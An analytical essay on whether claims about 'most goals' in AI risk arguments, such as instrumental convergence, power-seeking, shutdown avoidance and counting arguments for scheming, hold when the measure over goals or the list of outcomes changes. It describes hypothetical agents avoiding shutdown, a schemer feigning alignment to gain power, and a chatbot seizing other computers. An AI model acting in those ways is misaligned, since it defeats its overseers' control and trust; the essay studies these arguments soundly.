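# Which Conclusions About "Most Goals" Survive a Change of Measure

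## What "most goals" means and which claims are tested

Many arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence include a claim about "most goals". People argue that an AI with almost any goal would want more energy and computing power and would not want anyone to switch it off, or that very few of the goals an AI could have are good for people. These are claims about proportions, like "most Canadians live in cities", but there are infinitely many possible goals, so "most" means nothing until someone decides how much weight to give each part of the set. People who choose different weights can reach opposite conclusions, so it matters whether each famous claim about most goals still holds when the weights change.

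### Goals as functions

In decision theory, a goal is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number that is higher the more the agent wants that outcome. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), writes D(W) for how well the agent's desires would be satisfied if W turned out to be the actual world. A world is a complete history of the universe, so the function also covers histories in which the agent dies early or never exists. Any assignment of numbers counts as a goal, so an agent may want paperclips, digits of π or its own destruction.

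Suppose there are only three outcomes: candy, chocolate and a hug. A goal assigns a number to each, say 0.2 to candy, 0.9 to chocolate and 0.5 to the hug, so the set of all goals (the goal space) is ordinary three-dimensional space. With n outcomes it has n dimensions. Someone has to choose the list of outcomes, and a person who splits chocolate into dark and milk gets a different space and possibly a different meaning of "most".

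Alex Turner, who has proved theorems about when power-seeking is optimal, uses these outcomes in a small decision problem. The agent can take the candy now, which leaves it no further choices, or wait and then choose between the chocolate and the hug. If waiting carries no penalty and the agent cares only about what it ends up with, waiting is best whenever the agent prefers either the chocolate or the hug to the candy.

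If the three utilities are drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, ties have probability zero, and by symmetry each outcome has a 1/3 chance of being best. Candy is therefore best for 1/3 of goals and waiting for 2/3.

### Why "most" needs a measure

Counting goals cannot replace a distribution over them. Infinitely many goals put candy on top and infinitely many do not, and the two sets are the same size because their members can be paired one to one, just as doubling pairs the whole numbers with the even ones. More generally, Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many utility functions favour the one and infinitely many favour the other.

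Counting goals cannot define "most", so this report uses a measure, which is a rule that gives each set of goals a share of the whole. The measure here is always a probability distribution, so the total share is 1. "Most goals favour waiting" means that the goals for which waiting is best have a share above one half.

If utilities can be any real numbers, no probability distribution gives every goal equal weight. Suppose we divide the number line into intervals of length one and give each the same probability. The total must be 1, but infinitely many equal probabilities add up to infinity if each is positive and to 0 if each is zero. We therefore have to cap the range or make the probability tail off toward the extremes, and either choice favours some goals over others. Even with a cap, which distribution counts as "uniform" depends on the coordinates used to describe the goals, as in Bertrand's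 paradox about chords drawn at random in a circle.

Changing only the distribution can reverse the result in the candy problem. Suppose candy's utility still ranges uniformly from 0 to 1, but the utilities of the chocolate and the hug now range uniformly from 0 to 1/2. Half the time, candy scores above 1/2 and wins. In the other half, the three are on equal terms and candy wins one time in three. Candy is therefore best for 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 of goals, and waiting drops from 2/3 of goals to 1/3. Someone who proposed this uneven measure would have to justify expecting agents to feel so strongly about candy, but the even measure needs a justification too.

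Authors also disagree about how large a share of goals counts as "most". Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work, takes all programs of 20 to 1,000 bits in some simple programming language, keeps those that work as tractable utility functions, and sets the bar at 90% of them, a threshold it describes as arbitrary. The set is finite, so counting is possible in principle, but in practice the test is whether it intuitively looks as if 90% would agree. Counting every program equally is also a measure, and a peculiar one, because it gives almost no weight to the short programs that a simplicity prior would favour. Before any filtering, about 99.9% of the bit strings in that range are at least 991 bits long.

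Gallow's standard is much weaker. He calls an act convergent if, on a menu of N acts, a randomly drawn goal gives it a better than 1/N chance of being chosen. Waiting has a 2/3 chance on a menu of two, so it meets Gallow's standard but not Arbital's.

A claim about "most goals" also has to state whether it concerns first moves or whole plans. The candy problem has two first moves, taking the candy or waiting, but three complete plans: take the candy, wait for the chocolate, or wait for the hug. Under the even measure, each plan is best for exactly 1/3 of goals, so waiting is the best first move for 2/3 of them. A commenter on Gallow's draft raised this point against his result that random desires are as likely to favour one plan as another. The commenter seems right, since that result can hold even when nearly all the best plans start with the same move.

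### The claims

Three of the four claims below are versions of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with widely different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement in 2012. In Bostrom's version, attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, goal-preservation, cognitive enhancement, resources and better technology.

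The "so" in Bostrom's statement moves from the claim that these things would be useful to have to the claim that agents will pursue them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates the two claims, and so does Gallow. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him with most of his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Arbital similarly points out that a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. Showing that a means is better than doing nothing is not enough to show that agents will choose it, since another means may be better still. The claim about pursuit is the one to test, because it is the one that predicts behaviour.

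The claim about resources is Omohundro's. Computation and physical action use up space, time, matter and free energy, and he concluded that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." Arbital's examples are agents with little in common. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants diamonds both need matter and energy. Even an agent that wants only to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible would build a fortress around the button and store energy for repairs. By contrast, Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources would delay the milk. Gallow's case differs from Arbital's in how far ahead the goal extends, so the version worth testing concerns long-horizon goals, those that depend on what happens over a long stretch of time.

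The next claim is that most goals favour survival and open options. Omohundro and Bostrom both argued for survival on the grounds that an agent that still exists is more likely to get what it wants. Turner gave the idea a mathematical form, in which shutdown resembles taking the candy because it leads to one final state and closes off the rest. Counterexamples are easy to invent, such as Gallow's agent that wants only to destroy itself, but the claim is about a majority of goals, so a critic has to show that such goals have a large share.

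Turner and Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, go further and suggest that agents will tend to seek power. This claim requires a way to rank situations by how much power they give an agent, whatever it wants. A natural way is to take each goal, work out the best result an agent with that goal could get from the situation, and average over goals. That average depends on the measure over goals, so the measure is part of the definition of power. With all three utilities uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that has waited can expect 2/3 (the mean of the larger of two draws), and one that has taken the candy can expect 1/2. Under the lopsided measure, the figures are 1/3 and 1/2, so the ranking flips.

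The remaining claim is that aligned goals, the ones that are good for people, are rare. People often support it with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky pictures a huge map of possible minds, with all of humanity in a tiny circle in one corner. But the orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, so it doesn't establish how common any of them are. Calling the circle tiny requires a measure on the space of possible minds.

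Carlsmith has examined a variant about scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while it plans to gain power for its own ends. As quoted in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), the argument is that an AI that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any goal, since playing along serves them all. So there are "more" schemers, and other things equal we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a looser version more compelling, in which the possibility of a schemer deserves real weight because there seem to be lots of ways to end up with one. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that both versions rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is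 no reason to favour one. They argue that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks memorise their training data and learn nothing general.

Goal-preservation, also on Bostrom's list, is disputed for a reason that has little to do with measures. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that drops a goal does not, by doing so, fail to take the means to any goal it has. If that is correct, no choice of weights would make the claim hold.

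### Two positions on the measure

In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's post, one LessWrong commenter asked what counting contributes once some goals are much more probable than others. Suppose a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. Another commenter replied that such an argument of course needs a measure, and that the claim is that AI seems to care about things other than human values under all measures that seem reasonable or that people can reasonably define.

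A commenter on Gallow's draft took nearly the opposite view, saying that the notions of a "randomly selected goal" and of "most goals" are "highly arbitrary at best and incoherent at worst". The commenter thinks the only measure that isn't arbitrary is the distribution of goals that the actual training procedure would produce if it were run many times, and that it is far from obvious that this distribution is as malign as the arguments assume. The same commenter objects to Gallow's assumption that an agent's desire for one world carries no information about its desire for any other, because we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. Gallow reasonably asks critics of his distribution which other distribution we should use to understand the claim that an agent's desires are likely to favour seeking power.

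The claim that a conclusion holds under all reasonable measures is the bolder of the two positions, since a single reasonable measure that gave the opposite result would refute it. Its defenders can avoid refutation, however, by calling every such measure unreasonable. Using only the distribution that training induces prevents this, but nobody can write down that distribution for a large training run, and a different procedure would induce a different one. The claim also becomes one about most runs of a particular process rather than most possible goals.

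### The order of the test

Both positions are easier to judge if the choices are made in a fixed order. The first choice is the goal space, meaning which outcomes, states or histories get a utility. The second is the family of measures, which contains every measure one is willing to call reasonable. The family is fixed before anyone checks what each measure implies, so that nobody can exclude a measure because they dislike its answer. The next step is to look for a proof that the claim holds under every measure in the family, or for one measure in it that reverses the verdict. A claim is robust relative to that family if it holds under every measure in it.

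For the candy problem, the goal space is all triples of utilities. The first family contains every permutation-invariant measure, meaning one that stays the same when any two outcomes swap utilities, except those that give ties a positive probability. Waiting is best for exactly 2/3 of goals under every measure in this family. The proof is the same as for the uniform case, which used only the symmetry between the outcomes and the absence of ties. The claim is no longer robust if the family also includes independent uniform utilities with different ranges, because the lopsided measure is then a member, and waiting is best for only 1/3 of goals under it. The claim may still be true of the agents that some training process would produce, but finding out would require studying that process.

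## Choosing the space of goals

In the candy problem, the share of goals that favour waiting depends on how we count outcomes. The original problem has three. Suppose the candy comes in a red, green or blue wrapper, the agent can pick which, and we count each wrapper as a separate outcome. There are now five outcomes, each equally likely to be best if utilities are independent and uniform, and the agent can reach only two of them by waiting. The share of goals that favour waiting falls from 2/3 to 2/5, so a majority now favours not waiting, although the sweets and the rule for drawing utilities are the same.

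More generally, if taking the candy leads to k outcomes and waiting leads to m, waiting is best for m/(m + k) of goals under every permutation-invariant measure that rules out ties. Splitting the outcomes on one side finely enough brings that share arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Splitting every outcome into the same number of pieces does not change it (with three versions each of the candy, the chocolate and the hug, the share is 6/9, or 2/3).

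The wrapper trick works only if the agent can choose the wrapper. If the shop hands out wrappers at random, the value of taking the candy is the average of three utilities, which is rarely very high. Waiting is then best for 13/18 of goals, slightly more than before the split.

The trick also depends on the agent caring about wrappers. If it doesn't, its three candy utilities are equal and the figure for waiting returns to 2/3. So we can carry the old measure over to the longer list, and keep the old result, by putting all the weight on goals that ignore wrappers. But this measure is not permutation-invariant over the five outcomes, because swapping the utilities of the red candy and the hug usually produces a goal that depends on wrappers. The list of outcomes determines which measures are permutation-invariant, so "every permutation-invariant measure agrees" is a weaker assurance than it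 sounds.

### Final states, observations and actions

Wrapper colours are a silly example, but the same thing happens with goal spaces that people seriously propose. An agent could care about how things end up, about everything it observes along the way, or about its observations together with its own actions. Turner compared these using an imaginary agent that looks through a webcam at a grid of black and white pixels. At each of 50 time steps, the agent chooses a pixel to flip. If it chooses pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning that it goes on choosing pixels but its choices no longer affect what it sees. Turner asked how many goals favour starting with pixel 2 over pixel 1.

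Suppose first that the agent's utility depends on its observation history, the complete sequence of images it sees. If it chooses pixel 1, it dies, and only one sequence is possible. If it chooses pixel 2 on a 100 by 100 grid, it has 10,000 choices at each of the 49 remaining steps, which gives 10^196 sequences. By the same symmetry as in the candy problem, pixel 2 beats pixel 1 for all but about one goal in 10^196. (Turner's theorems are stated in terms of the rearranged versions of each goal.) If pixel 1 didn't kill the agent but limited it to two pixels from then on, 2^49 sequences, or about 5.6 × 10^14, would be possible, and the odds in favour of pixel 2 would still be more than 10^181 to one.

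Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, usually use a narrower kind of goal. They model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards, often with less weight on later ones. Turner applied this to a 2-by-2 grid of pixels, with the last image lasting forever, so that an agent maximizing its average reward cares only about where it ends up. Turner counts one final state for the dead agent and 16 for the living one, which gives survival a share of 16/17. The count for the living agent should be 8, because each step flips exactly one pixel, so the agent can't reach half of the images in a fixed number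 of steps. The share is then 8/9, which is still a majority but a much smaller one than for image sequences.

Suppose utility instead depends on action-observation histories, which record the agent's choices as well as the images. These histories include the dead agent's choices, even though they have no effect. On the large grid, the dead agent's one image sequence therefore splits into 10^196 different histories, while the living agent's sequences don't split at all, because the images already show which pixels it flipped. Each first move now leads to the same number of histories, so pixel 2 beats pixel 1 for exactly half of goals. Dying is still the best first move for only one goal in 10,000, but the same is true of every other first move. Turner says the best behaviour for a typical goal of this kind would look like random twitching.

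On the 2 by 2 grid, the three spaces compare as follows.

| What the agent can care about | Outcomes after pixel 1 (dying) | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Share of goals for which pixel 2 is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final image | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Whole sequence of images | 1 | about 3 × 10^29 | all but about 1 in 3 × 10^29 |
| Images and its own choices | about 3 × 10^29 | about 3 × 10^29 | 1/2 |

Adding or omitting detail about the outcomes can therefore strengthen a tendency or remove it. In another of Turner's examples, an agent can go left to two squares marked with triangles or right to three squares marked with circles and stars. Going right is best for 3/5 of goals if the agent can value each square separately, and for 2/3 if it can value only shapes. If an agent could value only whether it was alive or dead, survival would be best for only half of its possible goals, however many things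 it could do while alive.

These results are consistent because they are about different sets of goals. Among all goals over images and choices, those that ignore the agent's own choices have probability zero under a uniform measure, just as a flat sheet has zero volume. A claim can therefore be true of most goals in the larger space but false of nearly all the goals that ignore the agent's choices.

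### Every behaviour maximizes something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that when goals can be defined over histories, any way of behaving maximizes some utility function. The function gives 1 to whatever action the behaviour would include next, given the history so far, and 0 to every other action. Even a robot that does nothing but twitch maximizes such a function perfectly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly says that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, meaning that the agent's choices fit some utility function, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

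So a proof that rational agents maximize expected utility can't show, by itself, that they will try to survive or gain power. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against Shah's conclusion on the grounds that coherence being compatible with every behaviour doesn't settle which behaviour is probable. This seems right, and the orthogonality thesis likewise leaves open which of the possible goals are common.

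If utility attaches to action-observation histories and the measure is symmetric, every sequence of choices in the pixel world is best for the same share of goals, so the robot's twitching is best for as many goals as any other behavior. Someone who expects agents to seek survival therefore needs a separate reason to think that they will care about results more than about their own movements. Training that grades results is one such reason, since an agent that valued its own twitching would score badly. But this is a claim about how people train agents, and it doesn't follow from the size of the goal space.

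### Ofer's objection: any model can become a tree

Using states may not be safer, even though they needn't include the agent's actions. A commenter called Ofer argued that a modeller can always put the actions back in. *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (Turner, 2021) quotes Ofer's example of a student who writes about every action they take on a blog that no one reads. If the modeller counts the blog's text as part of the state, the state includes a record of the student's actions.

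We can draw an MDP as a graph, with a dot for each state and an arrow for each action. Different routes through the graph often meet. For example, a student who goes to the library and then the café may end up in the same state as one who goes to the café first. If each state contains a log of all past actions, the two students end up in different states, and routes never meet after they split. The graph is then a tree, and if the same number of actions is available in every state, every fork has the same number of branches.

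Suppose we then draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution (IID). All states at the same depth in the tree have trees of the same shape ahead of them, so they have the same power (the best achievable result, averaged over goals). Adding the blog to the model therefore removes every difference in power between these states, even though the blog doesn't change anything we would ordinarily call power.

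In the candy problem, for example, we can give an agent that has taken the candy two buttons that do nothing, and log which one it presses. Taking the candy then has two possible outcomes, as waiting does, so waiting is best for only half of goals. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the utility an agent can expect after taking the candy rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which is what it could expect after waiting.

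Ofer points out that if a state specifies the position of every atom, different sequences of actions will nearly always leave different traces somewhere, so the state serves as a log even if nobody adds one deliberately. Turner accepts that a deterministic, reversible world that the agent fully observes leaves us in basically the same position as using goals over actions and observations. Ofer concedes that the argument fails if the agent can lose all influence over its environment, since a dead agent leaves no new traces. But an agent locked in a small box can still move the atoms in the box. If goals give independent utilities to arrangements of atoms, the agent has as many distinct possible futures inside the box as outside it.

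### Turner's reply and what it secures

Turner once believed the results depended on subjective modelling choices, but came to think this was a mistake. When engineers build an agent, they decide what inputs it receives and what outputs it can produce. These choices, together with how the environment responds, determine the states and the transitions between them.

Turner uses Pac-Man as an example. If later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, because being caught leaves the agent on a game-over screen for good. Most would instead favour dying at once if the screen for being caught by the red ghost were really 5 googolplex different states, but Turner calls the claim that it is "both falsifiable and false". The claim would be true only if the agent's input distinguished that many game-over screens, which we can check from the encoding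 without running the agent.

One participant in the thread accepted the conclusion but not the argument, which they said only moves the subjectivity to the choice of encoding. Someone could encode Pac-Man with just three states (the start, the red ghost, and living happily ever after), and then avoiding the ghost would no longer count as seeking power. The same participant thought practical pressures rule out the extremes, since an agent with too few states would play badly and a model with as many states as Ofer's would be too unwieldy to use. Under the encodings in between, mostly the same actions may count as seeking power.

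Turner replied that the encoding doesn't have to be unique. To predict what agents will do, we take the real environment, consider the encodings people might supply, choose a distribution over reward functions for each, and work out what the theory implies. Turner finds it plausible that the choice of encoding will make little practical difference, but doesn't argue for this.

Ofer gave an example in which this choice makes a large difference. In it, a sales chatbot's state is all the text that it and the customer have written, including any messages it sends after the customer has closed the browser window. Every state then has equal power. Turner agreed, and added that most goals over such text would give the chatbot no reason to take over the world, because nothing that happens in the world can increase or reduce its ability to write. Ofer found this hard to accept, since a capable chatbot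 whose goal is to get the customer's money could seize control of other computers to get it and to stop anyone from interfering. They seem to have been discussing different questions, since Ofer had a particular, realistic goal in mind, while Turner meant most of the ways to assign rewards to states.

Ofer also argued that a log that influences nothing can't determine whether instrumental convergence applies to an environment. Turner answered by taking the distribution over goals from the model without the log and translating it into the model with the log. Every goal in the translated distribution ignores the log, so the conclusions stay the same. The tendency to avoid shutdown disappears only if we discard this distribution and spread rewards evenly over the new states. This is the same point as the one about wrappers, and I expect most people who share Ofer's intuition are thinking of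 the translated distribution.

The reply is partly right, because once people have built an agent, it is a matter of fact which states its input distinguishes. A critic therefore can't add a blog to the model merely to change the answer. But the facts won't always support instrumental convergence. The chatbot's past messages are in its input because its designers put them there, so by Turner's standard the log belongs in the model. The tree becomes lopsided again only if someone can cut the chatbot off. For agents that nobody has built yet, we have to guess the encodings.

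The encoding determines which reward functions the designers can express, but a trained agent may end up pursuing something other than what its reward function measures. Turner has since stressed this difference between rewards and goals. In 2023 he described the results on histories as correct in their narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, partly for this reason.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

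In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks a similar question about the outcomes of a single decision, using terms adapted from the decision theorist Leonard Savage. A decision is a small-world decision if at least one world could result from two different available acts. Otherwise, it is a grand-world decision, and each world contains enough information to tell which act the agent performed.

Suppose an agent can simply choose the candy, the chocolate or the hug, or it can enter a lottery that gives it one of the three with equal chances. In the small-world version, chocolate is chocolate however the agent gets it. The lottery is worth the average of the three utilities, which can't exceed the largest of them, so no goal makes the lottery better than every alternative. In the grand-world version, winning chocolate and choosing it are different outcomes, and an agent that enjoys surprises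 may prefer to win it. There are now six outcomes, and if their utilities are independent and uniform, the lottery is best for 1/6 of goals. (Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision every act is uniquely best for infinitely many goals.)

Gallow prefers grand worlds because the real world is a grand world. If an agent most wants to calculate digits of π and could take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms, we shouldn't assume in advance that it wouldn't object to the break. Gallow notes that many formal studies of instrumental convergence, including Turner's, start from small worlds.

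This is a good reason to use a space that contains goals about acts, but a weaker reason to give those goals nearly all the weight. The larger space still contains the small-world goals, which assign the same utility to chocolate won and chocolate chosen. Gallow draws the utilities of different worlds independently, which gives the small-world goals probability zero if the distribution is continuous. The real world being a grand world doesn't require their probability to be zero.

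Grand worlds alone don't remove the tendency to wait either. The original candy problem already fits Gallow's definition, since no outcome can follow both from taking the candy and from waiting, yet waiting is still best for 2/3 of goals. The tendency goes away only when the dead end leads to as many outcomes as the open path, as it does with an action log.

### Checking a list of outcomes

When someone makes a claim about most goals, we should ask who chose the list of outcomes. For Pac-Man, the engineers chose it when they chose the agent's inputs. For a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, the person making the argument usually chooses it, and may not realize they have done so.

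We should also ask what justifies separating the outcomes. A split is hard to justify if the agent can't tell the outcomes apart, as with the 5 googolplex game-over screens. If the agent can tell them apart but can't steer toward a particular one, as with the random wrappers, the split doesn't give it any more options. And if we have no reason to think the agent cares about the difference, we shouldn't assign the outcomes independent utilities.

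Finally, we can divide the listed outcomes more finely and check whether the conclusion changes. In the candy problem, splitting the candy into two outcomes produces a tie, and splitting it into three reverses the majority. The pixel agent's preference for survival is much harder to reverse when its goals concern image sequences on the large grid. Reversing it would require splitting the single death sequence into more than 10^196 outcomes, and even recording a complete action log only produces a tie.

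These counts assume that each new outcome's utility is unrelated to the others. If the utilities of the three wrappers always move together, waiting's share stays at 2/3. As those utilities become less closely related, its share falls toward 2/5.

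## Choosing which measures count as reasonable

Once we have a list of outcomes, we still have to decide which measures over goals to allow. Treating all goals alike because we know nothing about the agent's goal has most of the problems that philosophers and mathematicians found in this kind of reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI.

### The principle of indifference and Bertrand's chords

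The suggestion relies on the principle of indifference, John Maynard Keynes's name for the older rule that gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue that the rule works for dice because people manufacture them to be fair. If we were indifferent between all the orientations a die could land in, we would expect nearly every die to land tilted on an edge or a corner.

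The principle of indifference has a further problem when the possibilities are continuous. We need a measure before we can apply it, so we can't use it to choose the measure. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel uses the example of a random number between 2 and 4. Each single number has probability zero, so we instead give equal probabilities to intervals of equal length, and length is already a measure. On any continuum, once we have supplied a measure, the probability of a set is its measure divided by the measure of the whole.

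Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician, showed in the 1880s how much depends on the choice of measure. He asked how likely it is that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. A chord is longer exactly when it passes within half a radius of the centre, and there are at least three natural ways to work out how often that happens.

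- Pick both endpoints at random on the circumference. The chord is longer if the second endpoint lands in the third of the circumference opposite the first, so the probability is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord at right angles to the radius through that point. Half the points are close enough to the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
- Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. It has to fall in a disc with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

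Shackel tries to exclude the midpoint method because it gives probability zero to the set of all diameters, even though together they cover the whole disc. This doesn't seem to work, because the other two methods also give the diameters probability zero, although all three give different probabilities for a long chord. A second random endpoint has no chance of landing exactly opposite the first, and a random point on a radius has no chance of being exactly the centre.

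In 2026 a critic on LessWrong applied the paradox to AI goals. People who argue that few goals are compatible with human survival implicitly spread probability evenly over some space of goals, and the critic compared choosing that space to choosing a map projection. On a Mercator map Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, though it has about a fourteenth of the area. The critic concluded that "random" has no meaning until we know something about how the sampling works, but accepted that counting arguments can provide some evidence.

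One commenter replied that we could choose among many spaces, and that almost none of them give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The critic called this a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objection. Shackel considers the same move, called meta-indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to the methods themselves. Averaging Bertrand's three answers gives 13/36, but there are infinitely many other methods, so the average depends on a measure over methods, and we again have to choose a measure. To exclude the spaces that favour friendly minds, the commenter would need a reason other than the number of spaces that don't favour them.

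### Jaynes's symmetries

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought Bertrand's problem did have an answer. Bertrand doesn't say how large the circle is or where it lies, so Jaynes argued in 1973 that the answer shouldn't depend on either. He pictured someone tossing straws onto a floor from a distance. If we move the circle slightly or draw a smaller one, the straws that cross it should form chords with the same distribution as before. Only the radius method meets this requirement, so the answer is 1/2.

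This is a better argument than an appeal to ignorance alone, because it derives the measure from a stated symmetry. But the symmetry comes from the straws, which Bertrand didn't mention. Alon Drory argued in 2015 that Jaynes's approach yields all three answers, depending on how the chord is chosen. The same kind of invariance leads to 1/4 if a dart fixes the midpoint and 1/3 if a spinner picks the endpoints. Shackel objects that Jaynes solved a narrower problem than Bertrand's. He also cites Bas van Fraassen's point that the principle of indifference is supposed to determine which quantity is uniform, so we don't need it if someone has already told us.

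We can try Jaynes's approach on goals. Suppose an agent likes both chocolate and hugs, and all we know is that it would give up somewhere between 1/3 of a hug and 3 hugs for one chocolate. If this exchange rate is uniformly distributed, the agent values a hug more than a chocolate for only 1/4 of goals. We could equally ask how many chocolates it would give up for one hug, which is also between 1/3 and 3. If that rate is uniformly distributed instead, the agent values a hug more for 3/4 of goals, so inverting the exchange rate reverses the majority.

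If we have no more reason to expect a preference for chocolate than for hugs, swapping the two should leave the measure unchanged. The share of goals for which a chocolate is worth more than a hug must then be 1/2, ignoring ties. But this symmetry doesn't determine other shares. The share for which a chocolate is worth less than two hugs could be close to 1/2, if most goals have an exchange rate near 1/3 or 3, or close to 1, if most have a rate near 1. Making the logarithm of the rate uniform respects the symmetry and gives 82%, but countless other measures also respect it and give different numbers.

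The philosopher Michael Huemer would narrow the choice differently, by applying indifference only to variables that are explanatorily basic. If X causes Y, we may spread probability evenly over X but not over Y. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* discusses what this implies for AI. If an AI had a separate slot for its goal, and the contents of the slot explained its behaviour, Huemer's rule might license indifference over goals. Belrose and Pope doubt that AIs work this way, because they think attributing a goal to an AI is a way of summarizing its behaviour, which makes the behaviour more basic than the goal. Even if AIs do have goal slots, something in training explains what ends up in them, so I think Huemer's rule supports a training-induced measure over goals rather than a uniform one.

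### How a change of coordinates changes the share

Bertrand's radius method makes the chord's distance from the centre uniformly distributed, and his midpoint method makes the square of that distance uniform. We can likewise choose whether to make a goal's numerical parameter or its square uniform.

Let x be a number between 0 and 1 that measures the weight of human welfare in a goal, and consider the claim that most goals have x below 0.1. If x is uniform, 10% of goals do. If x squared is uniform, only 1% do, because x is below 0.1 when its square is below 0.01. If the tenth root of x is uniform, 79% do, because x is below 0.1 when its tenth root is below about 0.79. The claim is false under the first two measures and true under the third, although all three are uniform in some coordinate.

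Concern for human welfare has no standard unit, so someone who prefers to measure it by x rather than by the tenth root of x needs a reason. People may not call their measure a tenth root, but anyone who rates caring on a scale where most of the numbers describe slight differences between nearly indifferent agents is using something like it.

### What survives every change of coordinates

Shackel thinks that, for any number from 0 to 1, some measure on the chords would probably give that number as the answer to Bertrand's question. A similar result holds for goals and has a short proof.

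Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and every utility lies between 0 and 1, so the goal space is a cube with volume 1. Let a be the volume of the goals for which a claim is true and b the volume of the exceptions, with both greater than zero. Choose any p strictly between 0 and 1. Give each goal for which the claim is true the density p/a, and each exception the density (1 − p)/b. This density is positive everywhere, the total probability is 1, and the goals for which the claim is true have probability p.

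In the candy problem, waiting is best for 2/3 of the cube by volume. We can cut waiting's share to 10% by giving the goals for which it is best a density of 0.15 and the rest a density of 2.7.

This density jumps at the boundary between the two groups of goals. We can smooth the jump while changing the share by as little as we like. We can therefore construct one smooth density that gives the claim slightly less than p and another that gives it slightly more. Some weighted average of the two gives exactly p.

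We still need coordinates in which the smooth density is uniform. With a single coordinate x, we replace each value of x with the probability at or below it. This new coordinate is uniform, just as exam percentiles are uniform whatever the distribution of marks. With several coordinates, we do this for the first, then for the second among goals with the same value of the first, and so on. Because the density is smooth and positive, the change of coordinates is smooth in both directions.

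If a property holds for a set of goals with positive volume and fails for another such set, a uniform measure can make it true of 99% of goals or of 1%, depending on the coordinates. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse can stretch or squeeze a region, but it can't give positive volume to a set with zero volume. A claim that the property holds for more than half of goals therefore stays true under every such change only if the exceptions have zero volume. The exceptions then have measure zero under every measure that has a density, so the property holds for 100% of goals.

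Only a few interesting claims are that strong. Exact ties between two sweets occupy a flat slice of the cube, so in any smooth coordinates almost no goal is exactly indifferent between candy and chocolate. Dominance gives an even stronger result, with no exceptions. If an agent can choose between a menu with only candy and a menu with candy and chocolate, and choosing the longer menu carries no penalty, then the longer menu is at least as good for every goal. This holds even under a measure that puts all its probability on one goal. The claim that the longer menu is strictly better is less robust, since it fails for every agent that prefers candy.

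The proof shows that calling a measure uniform doesn't justify it, since almost any measure is uniform in some coordinates. It doesn't refute the claims people usually make about most goals, because its densities are built around the claim they are meant to reverse, and few people would call them reasonable. A claim about 2/3 of goals, or 90%, needs a family of measures narrower than "everything with a positive density", along with an argument for that restriction.

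### Infinitely many outcomes

The argument above used volume, which has no equivalent when there are infinitely many outcomes. A ball in an infinite-dimensional space contains infinitely many smaller balls of equal size that don't overlap. If each had the same positive volume, the large ball's volume would be infinite. If each had volume zero, the whole space would too in the standard cases, where countably many such balls cover it.

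When there are infinitely many outcomes, measures that look harmless can disagree completely. Suppose we draw the utility of each outcome independently from a normal distribution with mean 0. By the law of large numbers, as we include more outcomes, the average of the squared utilities approaches the variance with probability one. It therefore approaches 1 if the variance is 1, and 4 if the variance is 4. The average can't approach both values for the same goal, so the two measures put all their probability on sets of goals that don't overlap. The limiting average is below 2 for almost every goal under the first measure and for almost none under the second.

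The shape of the distribution causes the same problem as the choice of units, even though doubling every utility leaves an agent's preferences unchanged. One way to measure shape is to divide the mean fourth power of the utilities' distances from their average by the square of their mean squared distance. Changing the unit or the zero point doesn't affect this ratio. As the number of utilities grows, the ratio approaches 3 if they come from a normal distribution and 1.8 if they come from a uniform one, so these two measures also assign all their probability to separate sets of goals.

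A long finite list behaves in nearly the same way. With 1,000 outcomes, the average squared utility almost always falls between 0.85 and 1.15 when the variance is 1, and between 3.4 and 4.6 when it is 4. Some goals outside those ranges remain possible, so the measures have the same null sets, but that hardly helps anyone who wants to know which goals are typical. Claims that involve only a few outcomes are safer. If utilities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of any three outcomes is equally likely to rank highest of the three, whatever the variance and however long the list.

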